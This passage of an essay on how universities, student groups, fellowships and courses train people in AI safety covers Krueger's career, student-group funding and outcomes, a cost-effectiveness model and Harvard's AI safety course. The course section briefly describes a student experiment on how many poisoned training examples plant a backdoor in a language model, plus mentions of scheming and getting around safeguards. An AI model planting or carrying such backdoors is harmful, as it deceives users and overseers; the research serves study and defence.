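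Krueger's own forecasts have shortened. He told the Canadian MPs that superintelligent AI was about five years away if nobody acted, and a few months later he told Mattila that superhuman AI would probably arrive within four. On that estimate, his rule no longer favours starting a tenure-track job, let alone a doctorate.

### Computers, pay and supervisors

Several people told Krueger that universities could not afford the research that mattered. One reader of the 2021 post noted that almost all the important work on language in the previous three years had come from industry. A professor of language technology who cared about safety might therefore do little useful research, and have an effect only through students who went to work at companies. Krueger suggested working with industry and lobbying governments for a lot of money. He was also more optimistic than most about experiments on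 small, simplified problems.

A year later, he expected that public models and companies willing to give academics access would fill much of the gap. He also suspected that junior staff at the companies found large models clumsy to work with. Someone from DeepMind replied that this was mostly false because colleagues had already written tools for the common tasks. Krueger admitted that he had worked with large models less than he would have liked.

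Universities have far less money for AI research than AI companies. Krueger expected to spend about $1 million a year as a faculty member, at a time when AI safety funding was so plentiful that he thought it worth asking how to spend more than $10 million a year. Even $10 million is a small fraction of the cost of training a frontier model. "Computer science in academia is not structured to support that," Adam Gleave of FAR AI told Transformer. But access to resources also varies within the companies, and some employees said they had little more than academics.

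A university group can still study how a small model works inside, design tests, look for ways to make a model misbehave, or retrain a model with seven billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which is small by today's standards. Someone with a larger budget must then find the result promising enough to try it at full scale. This dependence limits the professor's own research more than it limits teaching, because students can learn a great deal about research by working on a small model.

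The average stipend for a doctoral student in computer science is roughly a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff, according to the newsletter Transformer. Krueger said he had basically ignored salary. The newsletter's writer thought even an altruist should consider it, because someone on an industry salary can give away far more.

Plenty of students already want to work on AI safety. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and that MATS is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Naomi Saphra, a Harvard researcher who studies the inner workings of AI models, called AI safety a "super, super hot topic" among students. Supervisors are harder to find, and one participant in a forum discussion about doctorates complained that academics willing to supervise safety research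 were "evaporating" into industry. This scarcity makes each remaining supervisor more valuable, which is probably a better argument for Krueger's choice today than the one he gave in 2021.

The argument assumes that companies won't train alignment researchers themselves. Another participant offered to bet that industry labs would train many more of them than universities. OpenAI and Anthropic often hire people without doctorates. One participant had joined OpenAI without an undergraduate degree, after publishing papers independently. They got regular advice there from a manager and other researchers, but warned that their case was unusual.

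### Papers, journals and forum posts

Universities reward publication, and people in AI safety disagree about whether this helps the field. *The role of academia in AI Safety*, a forum post, argues that publishing forces researchers to replace vague ideas with concrete problems, and that the public relies on academia to tell knowledge from quackery. One critic replied that academics work on whatever they can do with current systems and prefer parts of the problem that don't take long. The critic wrote that universities might solve alignment in a hundred years, "but we need it in 10".

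A more moderate reply was that it depends on the project and the person. Someone who is already a professor is well placed to do safety research at a university, while someone without the right credentials is not. The person who gave this reply also doubted that endowing a professorship in AI safety would achieve much, because the university would spend the money on what its professors were already doing and add "AGI safety" to its press releases. This person thought donors would do better to support a particular project under a particular professor.

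In *Publish or perish*, from March 2023, Krueger urged safety researchers, wherever they worked, to make their work understandable to existing academic fields. He had asked people outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. According to Transformer, they told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write a machine learning paper, and that they were too busy.

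Some readers objected, including one who wrote that funders already paid thousands of people to produce work that academics could easily judge, and asked what another dozen would change. The reply was that nobody was paying those thousands for the right kind of work. A more serious objection is that academic publishing is slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that three months at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world".

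Staying outside has disadvantages too. Krueger once wrote that LessWrong had endorsed arguments that were "basically just wrong" because they depended on unstated assumptions, such as that AI systems will be rational agents. He thought these arguments led machine learning researchers to conclude that the forum's members were at the peak of "mount stupid", the popular name for the point where people know least and feel most confident. Researchers in language technology similarly complained that the new enthusiasts for studying the insides of models kept rediscovering existing methods. Some academics also distrusted the safety community because they thought it was trying to recruit them.

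A professor who belongs to both the machine learning and AI safety communities can help here. In Krueger's first year at Cambridge, several fairly senior people in machine learning came to him with their own worries about AI. He thought they were right to doubt the safety community's solutions, though most did not know its research. They might have been more hesitant to approach an employee of an AI company or a stranger on a forum.

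Academic freedom matters mainly for people who want to say unwelcome things. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a "much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Professors don't have to satisfy a communications department, but they do need grants. Federal agencies in the United States have shown little interest in alignment research, so much of the money comes from donors linked to effective altruism. Since January 2024 the largest of them, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI, some of it at universities. Professors funded this way are independent of the AI companies but still depend on their donors.

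### Whether to start a doctorate

A student has to decide whether to do a doctorate long before applying for a professorship. Someone who abandoned a doctorate in AI safety in Germany argued against doing one, saying that most academic papers never affect anything outside universities. People inside a company hear which safety problems are urgent and can put a solution straight into use. Doctoral students may see their supervisor for an hour a week, wait months to learn whether an idea worked, and are often unhappy. The degree takes three to seven years, and AI employers care more about good work than about qualifications. The leaders of the teams at Google and Anthropic that study the insides of models have no graduate degrees.

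The same person also gave a good argument for doing a doctorate. A safety organisation that loses one applicant will hire another who also cares about safety. A student who enters an ordinary doctoral programme may take the place of someone with no interest in safety, and so add one person to the field. The professor of algebra is the opposite case, because a replacement would teach the same course. The argument works only in departments where most applicants want to do something else. A doctorate also gives a student time to have ideas, watch them fail and learn to pick better ones. One reader added that it is the easiest way to get paid for research without already having a doctorate.

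Krueger still thought in 2022 that universities were the best place to train people quickly and give them credentials, even if AI was coming fairly soon. He enjoyed being a professor "tremendously" and found it far better than being a student. He had found it hard to study where hardly anyone understood or cared about the risk, and he advised people starting graduate school to coordinate to end up in the same place.

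### The professor on leave

Krueger's public work soon took up more of his time. In 2023, while at Cambridge, he initiated the statement on extinction that Bengio, Hinton, Altman and hundreds of others signed. It probably reached more people than his teaching ever will. He then helped to set up the British government's AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, but left in early 2024 after about six months. He told Mattila that he left mainly because he thought the institute's safety tests gave false assurance and because he could not continue his public outreach there, an objection he had also made to working at companies.

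Krueger moved from Cambridge to the University of Montreal, where he had been a student, and in 2025 became a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, according to CIFAR's *David Krueger*. That November he announced a new non-profit, Evitable, that aims to persuade the public to stop the race to build superintelligent AI. Evitable says one way to do this would be an international agreement to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. In 2026 Krueger wrote that he was working on Evitable full-time. He took leave from the university for the year and stopped accepting new students.

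He has put aside, at least for now, the mentoring that was his main reason for choosing a university. This is consistent with his three questions. He still expects to have an effect through other people, but there are perhaps four years left, which is enough time for voters and politicians to act but too little for first-year doctoral students. He has also lost confidence in the work the students would do, since Evitable argues that most current safety work is unlikely to be enough if alignment is hard.

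His university post still helps him get a hearing. The Canadian parliament listed him by his university title. In September he said that Amodei's plan to slow down did not go far enough, and called for an immediate, indefinite international moratorium on frontier AI. *Human extinction 'just a matter of time'* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) introduced him as an assistant professor of AI when it reported this. Evitable, which he founded, names his credentials as one of three things that set it apart from similar groups. One donor explained a decision to give by citing the extinction statement, his training under Bengio and his work with Hinton. The statement came from his time as a professor, but he trained under Bengio as a student.

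These credentials took time to acquire. Krueger trained in Montreal from 2013 to 2021, so someone starting the same path now would be ready to campaign as a professor in the mid-2030s. Evitable admits that campaigning could make AI a partisan issue or damage the reputation of the whole AI safety community, risks that supervision mostly avoids. Krueger may also have less job security than he hoped for in 2021, when he counted tenure among the advantages of a university. Five years later, after changing universities once, he is still an assistant professor, a rank that usually comes before tenure.

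## AI safety groups run by university students

By the time Krueger stopped taking new doctoral students, several hundred students were learning about unfriendly AI in groups they ran themselves. Alexander Davies started the Harvard AI Safety Team in the spring of 2022 to encourage undergraduates to go into technical safety research. Three months later it had a little over fifteen active members, nearly all of whom were seriously considering such a career, according to *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team*. A sister group, MIT AI Alignment, began the same year. Student groups do much of what a concerned professor might do, sooner and more cheaply, so they are a good way to find out how much of that work needs a professor.

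### From a reading group to a job

In autumn 2022 the organisers advertised on the mailing lists of advanced mathematics and computer science classes, and asked well-connected students to write to their friends. They presented alignment mainly as an interesting technical problem and secondarily as a moral one, much as Muehlhauser had hoped to do with *Open Problems in Friendly AI*. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* reports that more than 230 people applied to the introductory course, about 130 enrolled, and about 60 were still attending near the end of term.

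The course consisted of thirteen reading groups that met for two hours a week. Participants read the week's papers in the room and then discussed them, which the organisers thought worked much better than homework. Organisers at Georgia Tech set homework and found that many students skipped it. All but one of the discussion leaders had done research on their group's topic, and most were doctoral students. The favourite subject was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, but it came in the seventh and eighth weeks, after many people had dropped out.

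The MIT group (MAIA) currently runs an eight-week course with no work between meetings. The course starts with how neural networks learn and how fast AI is improving, according to MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026). Participants then study two ways alignment can fail. People may give a system the wrong goal, or the system may learn a different goal from the one they intended.

Organisers use the course to find the most able and interested students, then help them go further. In 2022 the Harvard and MIT groups paired twenty students with research mentors, planned a machine learning bootcamp for January, and took 85 people on two retreats with guests from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a safety non-profit. The research projects were mostly a way for students to learn, and one organiser had warned students that some were unlikely to help with alignment.

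Gabriel Wu joined a weekly discussion of existential risk in a Harvard dining hall as a freshman. Members of the group pushed him to apply for things, and he went to an interpretability bootcamp, interned at Redwood, and came back to run the Harvard group. He now works on alignment at OpenAI. Adam Kaufman met the head of Redwood at one of the group's retreats, trained at Redwood, and stayed. Both told their stories to Asya Bergal, who makes grants at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), for *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026).

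The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative, in Atlanta, relies heavily on private conversations, and its leaders have about four a week with newcomers. One organiser had dinner with a student called Parv, who was helping to run the group within about a week and is now chief of staff at METR.

### Who pays, and what professors do

Running a good group takes money and a lot of time. In 2022, more than a dozen organisers each spent over ten hours a week on the Harvard and MIT programmes. Open Philanthropy gave $612,470 for the MIT group's running costs and office, through the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, which also supports the Harvard group. The organisers thought an office might help keep participants, because in 2022 Harvard had one and MIT didn't, and MIT lost far more of its participants.

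In July 2025 Open Philanthropy handed the funding of student organisers to Kairos, a non-profit then about a year old. Kairos's *Pathfinder Fellowship* gives organisers a mentor and covers expenses ranging from computing to pizza. Graduate students can also apply for a stipend. In 2026 Coefficient Giving gave Kairos $50 million for two years. Kairos has grown from supporting 15 organisers a semester to supporting more than 100. Student groups therefore depend on a single donor even more than professors of AI safety do.

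Many universities still have no group. Chin and Rodskog (2026), in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, counted groups at only 37 of the top 100 universities in the United States. They attribute this partly to the burden on founders, who have to become "the AI safety person" on campus, usually alone.

Professors have played a small part, mostly as guests. David Bau of Northeastern University and Brad Knox of the University of Texas spoke at a Harvard–MIT workshop in April 2025, according to CAIAC, a Columbia student group that attended. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center organised a series of events with the Harvard group that spring. At Georgia Tech, students taught faculty through an afternoon crisis simulation in which professors had to respond to cyberattacks and a possible biological attack, according to Georgia Tech's *Faculty, Students Pilot AI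 Crisis Simulation*.

### What becomes of the members

According to MAIA, the MIT group now has over 300 active members and more than 1,300 people in its online discussion space, and current and former members have written 43 papers. The Harvard group, now called AISST, counted over 24 papers and policy works from its members in a single summer (AISST, 2024). These numbers are large for student clubs, but they don't include people who came for a term and left.

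Georgia Tech's group has published a fuller account. The table gives combined totals for the group's two introductory courses, one technical and one on policy, in autumn 2025 and spring 2026. The third line is an estimate based on the share of people who kept attending, about half in the technical course and 85% in the policy course.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Applications | 359 |
| Places given | about 169 |
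| Still attending at the end | about 100 |
| Members placed in paid fellowships or full-time jobs | more than 15 |

There was roughly one placement for every eleven people admitted, in what the organisers call an outlier year. Some of those placed had probably joined earlier. The year before, fewer than 20% of those who took the introductory course became engaged members, but over 90% of the organisers and engaged members had taken it, according to *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*.

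Several attempts to take people further failed. About forty people joined study groups for a demanding technical curriculum, with help only on request, and two of them still work with the AI safety group. The organisers supervised six research projects themselves and expect two to produce something publishable. They also helped people plan short research projects around the interests of outside mentors, but nobody carried on independently afterwards.

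Kairos has counted about 80 people who took part in one of its programmes and now have full-time jobs at organisations it considers central to AI safety. An AI agent searched for them and staff checked each one. The count includes people from SPAR, its remote research programme, as well as student organisers.

The most widely cited evidence for university groups is a 2023 survey of 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks or likely to do so. Open Philanthropy asked them to name the four biggest influences on their careers, without suggesting any answers. The most common answer was a university group, named by 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours (20%), conferences on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible (12%), and Yudkowsky's writing (11%). Two percent named MATS. The list of common answers includes Bostrom and the philosopher Peter Singer for their writing,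 but no professor for teaching or supervision.

The funder surveyed people about programmes it had paid for, and found some of those people through the programmes, so the percentages are probably too high. Most of the answers also concern 2020 to 2022, when few groups devoted to AI safety existed. Bergal notes that many people then came to the subject through effective altruism, so much of that 25% must be due to effective altruism groups. Chin and Rodskog use the figure as evidence for AI safety groups, which may work equally well but have different members and a different message.

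### MATS and the queue for mentors

Students at Stanford started MATS, which takes people at a later stage than the student groups do. In summer 2026 it had 120 fellows and 100 mentors from places such as Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute. Fellows for the following winter get $19,200, another $24,000 for computing, and free housing. MATS says that 75% of those who finished before 2026 now work in alignment, transparency or security. That share is much easier to reach with people who have already chosen the field than with undergraduates who have come for an introduction.

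The twentyfold rise in applications over three years that Transformer reported must have come mostly at the start, because MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives 1,184 completed applications for the sixth main cohort and 2,210 for the tenth, in summer 2026. MATS made about 120 offers for the tenth cohort, or one for every eighteen applicants. A language model removes clearly unsuitable applicants and helps score the rest, and mentors choose from the best 600 or so.

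This queue makes the student groups' placements look less impressive, because if a Georgia Tech student hadn't won a place at MATS, a runner-up nearly as good would probably have taken it. More mentors would make a bigger difference, and professors can serve as mentors.

In a 2025 survey, 123 former MATS fellows described how the programme had helped them. They most often mentioned research skills (32 people), a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). MATS warns that successful fellows were more likely to reply. Student groups can provide connections, but few can offer a reference that an employer would trust.

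### The Center for AI Safety's model

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published an attempt to work out what student programmes are worth. Its unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability who is at the peak of a career in machine learning. The topic must be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which is research on making AI systems hard to fool with specially altered inputs. Other work counts for more or less than this. The formula for one participant is

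QARYs = *s* × *a* × ∫ *h* × *r* × *p* × *d* × *q* d*t*

The integral adds up a career over 60 years, where *h* is time spent on research, *r* is the relevance of the topic, *p* is productivity compared with the person's peak, *d* is a discount for work done later, and *q* is the chance that the person is still in AI. Outside the integral, *a* is ability and *s* is the value of the person's job compared with a research scientist's, which is 10 for a professor and 0.1 for an engineer or doctoral student. The programme's benefit is the total with the programme minus the total without it.

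*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* starts with an invented programme that spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, graduates in two years, and works until year 60. With the programme they would study adversarial robustness, and without it something useless for safety. Everything else is equal to 1, so each student is worth

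0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs

and the ten together are worth 11.6. Dividing by $0.2 million gives 58 QARYs per million dollars.

The total changed when the Center replaced these simple inputs with estimates for a well-funded student group at a top university, costing $350,000.

| Estimates added, step by step | QARYs |
|---|---|
| Cost and number of participants | 180 |
| Chances of getting each kind of research job | 170 |
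| Ability and relevance of the research | 980 |
| Productivity, leaving AI, and the discount for later work | 50 |

The final figure of 50 QARYs means 140 per million dollars. The next table compares this with some of the Center's other estimates.

| What the money pays for | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
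| Summer course in machine learning safety | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| An excellent scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| An excellent doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Workshop for professionals at NeurIPS, a major AI conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |

The student group is about as good as the scientist. Neither comes anywhere near the workshop, whose audience already knows how to do research.

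Much of this result comes from the discount. The Center for AI Safety values research 20% less for each year it has to wait because each person counts for more while a field is small, as one of Krueger's readers also argued. At that rate, a career from year 2 to year 60 is worth 2.9 years instead of 58, and the ten hypothetical undergraduates produce about 0.6 QARYs instead of 11.6. One year of research today equals six years of research eight years from now. If better AI systems instead made later research 20% more valuable each year, a year of research today would equal less than three months of research eight years from now, according to the Center's introduction to the models.

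The estimate depends even more on which research is considered relevant. The Center admits that two plausible opinions on this can produce estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand. It gave some topics ten times the value of adversarial robustness and others no value, and anyone who shares Soares's doubts about most alignment research would get a much lower estimate.

Most inputs came from quick guesses that the staff then adjusted. One reader searched the published code for the excellent scientist's tenfold ability and found that every ability setting they checked equalled one. Another asked which inputs came from evidence and which from the staff's own views. The model is most useful for comparing student programmes, since changing the discount usually leaves their order much the same. The exception is the student group, which ranks first if the discount is very high and joint last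 if it is very low, because its older members will start research sooner.

The main news since 2023 is that Kairos now expects its most promising people to become useful in five to nine months, down from its earlier estimate of one to three years. By "most promising" it means roughly the top tenth of people in SPAR and the top third in student groups. With the Center's discount, a career that starts after seven months is worth about 37% more than the same career starting after two years. That strengthens the case for groups, though much less than a change of opinion about relevance would.

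The QARY has also become a less useful measure, because it gives no value to the work of politicians, lobbyists or people who run organisations. In April 2026, Kairos argued that AI safety now had a greater shortage of these generalists than of researchers.

The consultancy Arb Research later studied a different programme, AI Safety Camp, in which newcomers do research in teams. The resulting *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* put the usual cost of training someone in AI safety for a year at $53,000, and concluded that the camp recruited researchers for about that or less. It tentatively judged the camp slightly better value than funding a typical safety project, but warned that this verdict depended heavily on one's views about AI safety and could change once somebody assessed how good the new researchers were. Trevor Levin, who helped organise the Harvard and MIT retreats, warned in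 *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research* (2022) that three recruits may contribute less than an organiser would have in 5% of a career, because a few people do most of the good work. A year later, Levin withdrew the post's main conclusion in favour of work on AI policy, but stood by much of the reasoning.

### Would they have come anyway?

The organisers at Georgia Tech and the people Bergal interviewed have noticed that almost everyone who wins a competitive fellowship, or seems likely to stay in AI safety, was interested early on. Kaufman had thought since childhood that superintelligence would be frightening, though he did not expect it in his lifetime.

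They reply that students can easily lose interest. Kaufman said that without the Harvard group he would have been "more depressed and confused about what I should do." Max Nadeau, who now makes grants for technical safety research, said he had only a vague idea until he learned through the group that people were already working on the problem. Kairos adds that many of the people it counted had met no other AI safety organisation, and that it surveys participants before and after its programmes.

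Often a student group only brings forward the date when someone starts working on AI safety. Catherine Brewer, now a grantmaker in AI governance, thought that friends at Oxford had brought forward her serious interest in AI safety by perhaps six months. Suppose that the decisive period lasts seven years and that training takes one. Someone who would otherwise never have joined then contributes six person-years, while someone who joins six months earlier adds half a person-year. A group would have to speed up twelve people by six months to add as much work as it does by recruiting one person who would never have joined.

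Even so, the groups do not need many real converts. A dozen organisers working ten hours a week for thirty weeks put in 3,600 hours, or 1.8 years of full-time work. If the group's $350,000 could otherwise have paid for 0.7 of a year of an excellent scientist's work, the group uses the equivalent of 2.5 person-years in total. One real convert every two years would make up for this, as long as the convert is as good as the people whose time the group used and does not take someone else's place.

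Comparing the careers of applicants who just got into a group with those who just missed would be a better way to measure the group's effect than asking people to remember it. The group at Georgia Tech could do this, since it rejected about 164 of its 244 applicants in autumn 2025, including some its organisers now think were excellent. No group seems to have published such a comparison.

### Other objections, and what organisers say

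Naomi Saphra told Transformer that academics had viewed the existential risk community with the suspicion one has of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion." Student groups invite the comparison more than most, because they offer free food, retreats and new friends, and pay close attention to promising newcomers. Georgia Tech's organisers advise telling such people that they would make good organisers, because raising someone's ambitions "is often a self-fulfilling prophecy." Kairos is building a shared database of people who have taken part in programmes or applied for jobs, so that employers can find them.

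Organisers can answer some of these criticisms. The Harvard and MIT groups held a debate on whether reinforcement learning from human feedback does more harm than good, and an organiser at the University of Southern California reported that a good part of the group's members were still not convinced that AI threatened humanity's existence. Kairos says people can see everything in their database profiles and leave at any time. MAIA describes itself as a club for people worried about human extinction. But in 2022 the groups introduced the interesting mathematics first and extinction later, which could look like a trick to a student who later learned of the order.

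Some members also go to frontier labs. OpenAI and Anthropic come first on MAIA's list of places where its members and alumni have worked. Nobody seems to have published how many of them do safety work there and how many make the models more capable. MATS's alumni survey doesn't separate the two groups clearly. In its latest cohort, 94% of respondents count as working at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a frontier lab, so the categories must overlap almost completely or contain a mistake. On the rough figures from the discussion of Hinton's students, an average person who moves into capabilities research does little harm compared with the good one safety researcher does. The groups should worry more about their most brilliant members, whom they try hardest to attract.

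Bergal thinks many of the newest members of Anthropic's safety teams would do more good by building organisations that bring others in, but does not object to the teams themselves. One reader of the post expected recent recruitment to produce few new lab employees and called that "a plus not a minus."

The objection about leaving university comes from Kairos's own account, which cites students dropping out to do direct work, among other "highly risky lateral moves," as a reason people now become useful so quickly. Kairos takes this as a sign that people feel the urgency. Whether these students are right to leave depends on timelines. If the decisive period ends in seven years, a student who leaves two years before graduating does seven years of work instead of five, a gain of 40%. If it ends in twenty, the gain is 11%, and the student has a career without a degree. Taking leave is safer.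 Nadeau spent a semester away from Harvard as an intern at Redwood and then went back to graduate.

A commenter on Bergal's post thought that about half of the people who start in the coming year might never catch up with AI systems at AI research, which would make the early stages of recruitment a poor investment. Kairos's figure of five to nine months is the best answer to that, but it applies only to its strongest people. Another commenter had met dozens of people with experience in other good causes who seemed to feel pressured to work on AI regardless of their skills. Someone replied that Kairos had tried to word its decision letters so that people better suited to other work would consider that work.

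### What a professor can add

The alignment researcher Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, once observed that professors are harder to persuade than fellow students but have more influence. The AI safety group at Georgia Tech benefited from this influence when its organisers met about eight professors they had not known before. The meetings led to several research projects, a free conference room, and promises from at least six professors to contribute to an AI safety research centre, which the dean of the College of Computing has allowed to go ahead.

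The students most need supervisors. Georgia Tech's organisers say that people who finish the introductory course have no obvious next step, because they are not yet good enough for MATS and few of the faculty work on AI safety. The students' own attempts at supervision mostly failed for lack of time. A Harvard organiser thought that about an hour a week from an experienced mentor was plenty for a project team. Over thirty weeks of term, that would take a professor less than one working week, and the professor could then write the kind of reference that students can't write for each other.

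A professor also stays at the university longer than student organisers, who graduate within a few years. 80,000 Hours warns that groups easily fall apart without strong organisers. A professor who knows the group can keep its room, find the next organiser and tell a student who is about to drop out how to ask for leave instead.

A professor does not need to be an expert on AI to help start a group. When Chin and Rodskog asked for help in finding founders, a reader promised to send the appeal to their father, a semi-retired professor of electrical engineering at the City College of New York who teaches one course. If one of his students starts a group, he may do more to reduce the risk from unfriendly AI by passing on the appeal than most professors do by teaching a whole course.

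## University courses on AI safety and what classes change

Student groups study AI safety in their spare time, usually taught by other students. A course that counts towards a degree gives students an experienced teacher, assistants who mark their work and a reason to finish. In April 2023 Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist at Harvard, devoted one three-hour lecture of his deep learning course to AI safety, as he described in *Thoughts on AI safety* (2023). By the autumn of 2025 he was teaching a full-term course on the subject.

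### Barak's course at Harvard

Barak works part-time at Harvard and part-time on OpenAI's alignment team. His course, CS 2881R, was open to students from Harvard and MIT. To get in, they had to complete a "Homework Zero" that involved reproducing emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in unrelated ways, according to *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025). Roy Rinberg, the head teaching assistant, reports in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course* that 274 people applied and about 70 took the course. About half were experienced undergraduates, and perhaps a fifth of the others were doctoral students.

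Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025) lists thirteen weekly meetings of nearly three hours each. They covered how companies train models, how attackers get around safeguards, economics and military uses, among other topics. The two meetings most relevant to unfriendly AI were on whether AI could speed up its own development and on scheming, in which a system hides its real aims.

Students reproduced a published result with a small variation of their own. They then wrote a five-to-ten-page paper, usually in groups, and presented a poster. The course could reimburse each group up to about $500 for computing, though most spent much less.

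Harvard's *Student Final Projects* (2025) includes most of the roughly 23 final projects, some of which are useful research. One group retrained a small language model 175 times on data with different proportions of poisoned examples, to see how many it takes to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. The backdoor worked half the time when 3.6% of the examples were poisoned. Near that threshold, identical data produced a backdoor in some runs but not others.

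Another project repeated an Anthropic experiment in which models seemed to detect when researchers inserted a concept into their internal activity. A small model named the concept only 20% of the time, and its success depended heavily on the wording of the question. Rinberg thinks universities are well placed for this kind of checking, because many safety papers report that something worked without looking into when it stops working.

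### What the students said afterwards

In the students' evaluation of the course (Harvard 2025), 23 of the 35 who gave an overall rating called it excellent. Thirty-two students also said whether the course had affected their plans for future study or work. Nine answered "very much so", nine "quite a bit", eight "moderately", five "somewhat" and one "not at all". Counting everyone who skipped the question as unaffected, 18 of the 65 people enrolled, or 28%, reported a considerable effect.

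The students weren't asked in which direction their plans had changed. One now considered AI safety the world's most important problem and wanted to work on it more. Another had learned "not to fear the rapid growth of AI", and a third still thought of AI as a normal technology that would cause harms like scams and lost jobs. A student interested in making AI more capable had concluded that safety research was worth following because it could also produce better models.

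Many of the students were interested in AI safety before they enrolled. Jay Chooi, who wrote up the opening lecture with Siwek and Wang, was already helping to run Harvard's AI safety student group. Anyone willing to do homework to get into a course probably cares about the subject. Rinberg also ran his own survey, which 21 students answered, and some said the course had confirmed an existing interest.

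The course only needs to convert a few people, though. The professor in the simple model converts one person every two years, and a course with 65 students a year would match that by converting one student in 130.

Running the course also takes a lot of work from people other than the professor. Rinberg put in a lot of time, and students credited one assistant with much of the work in their comments. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving offered to help other universities with the administrative costs of running a version of it. Harvard offered the course again in autumn 2026, with guests including security researcher Nicholas Carlini and OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, according to Barak (2026).

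### When the teacher works for an AI company

In the syllabus, Barak told students that he worked at OpenAI and said he would consider the course a great success if its graduates worked on AI safety anywhere, including at OpenAI's competitors. A few weeks into the term, he admitted in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* that he found it easier to get speakers from OpenAI and knew its methods best. But he had confirmed seven speakers from elsewhere, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Redwood Research and Apollo Research.

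One student complained that the course took the industry's work on safety "as gospel" and left too little time to question the guest speakers. The same student thought that posting nearly every meeting on YouTube discouraged frank discussion. That second complaint seems to have been a minority view, since 27 of the 29 people who answered the question felt comfortable expressing opinions on controversial topics. But several others in Rinberg's survey wanted more chance to challenge the speakers.

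One reader of Rinberg's account worried that courses close to OpenAI might neglect the dangers of AI capable of improving itself in favour of harms that embarrass the company in the short term. OpenAI says openly that it wants to develop such AI, which the reader considered extremely dangerous. Barak did devote a meeting to self-improvement, with readings on how fast it might go. Another reader thought courses with company ties were acceptable if the teacher made clear that many reasonable people consider the companies highly irresponsible. This reader was more concerned that the people most worried about AI rarely get the chance to teach such a course.

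Barak's second job may also give his students some influence that a professor without a company post could not offer. After they tried writing their own rules for how an AI should behave, he said the discussion might affect his thinking about future changes to OpenAI's rules for its models.

### Other courses

Harvard's course is unusually well documented. The others publish their syllabuses but, it seems, neither enrolment figures nor student evaluations.

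Stanford's CS 120 deals mainly with current problems, such as unfair or easily fooled systems, and touches on future risks. The course has lectures, readings, quizzes and a final project. Its autumn 2025 schedule includes two OpenAI speakers on mental health and a visitor from Chicago on social choice theory, the mathematics of combining many people's preferences (Stanford, 2025).

At the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Scott Niekum teaches a three-credit course on how machines can learn what people want from their behaviour and preferences. The university's *CS 690S* (2026) lists the course for spring, and its *Computer Science 690S* (2026) lists it again for autumn. The AI company Thinking Machines gave students in a UC San Diego course access to its tool for retraining models, according to the university's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI* (2025), which adds that sponsors have no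 say in grades or content.

Few students take specialised courses like these, but a general course can cover the subject too. The University of Texas at Austin opened a course on AI to its whole community, and *The Essentials of AI for Life and Society* (2025) lists a lecture by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson on alignment and existential threats.

*Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (2026) describes an ordinary introductory course that begins with the risk from AI. Students play Frank Lantz's browser game, in which the player is an AI that makes paperclips, and record their progress in a shared spreadsheet. They then write two or three pages connecting the game to an idea about AI, such as instrumental convergence or the orthogonality thesis. Instrumental convergence is the claim that systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same intermediate goals,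 such as getting money and computing power. The orthogonality thesis holds that a highly intelligent system can have almost any goal. The assignment needs no extra mathematics and leaves the rest of the term for the usual material.

### The meat experiments

The best evidence that a class can change what people do comes from philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) describes a 2017 experiment with 1,332 students in four large classes. For one week, about half the students studied the ethics of eating meat and the others the ethics of giving to charity. The meat groups read a ten-page article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that eating meat is wrong, and discussed it for fifty minutes with a teaching assistant. They could also watch an eleven-minute film about factory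 farms.

The researchers then examined 13,642 purchases that 495 of the students made with campus dining cards. Peter Singer, famous for his arguments against eating meat, and Bradford Cokelet expected the lesson to reduce meat purchases. Eric Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change, because his earlier research found that professors of ethics behave no better than other professors.

Schwitzgebel was wrong, and the three researchers repeated the experiment in 2019 with some changes. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) covers 730 students who all had the lesson, about half of them with the film. This time the researchers compared the purchases of 113 of these students with those of 226 students from outside the classes. The table shows the share of purchases containing meat, leaving out anything under $4.99 to exclude most snacks.

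| Group | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, discussed eating meat | 52% | 45% |
| 2017, discussed charity | 52% | 52% |
| 2019, discussed eating meat and saw the film | 51% | 37% |
| 2019, discussed eating meat without the film | 50% | 47% |
| 2019, no lesson | 52% | 53% |

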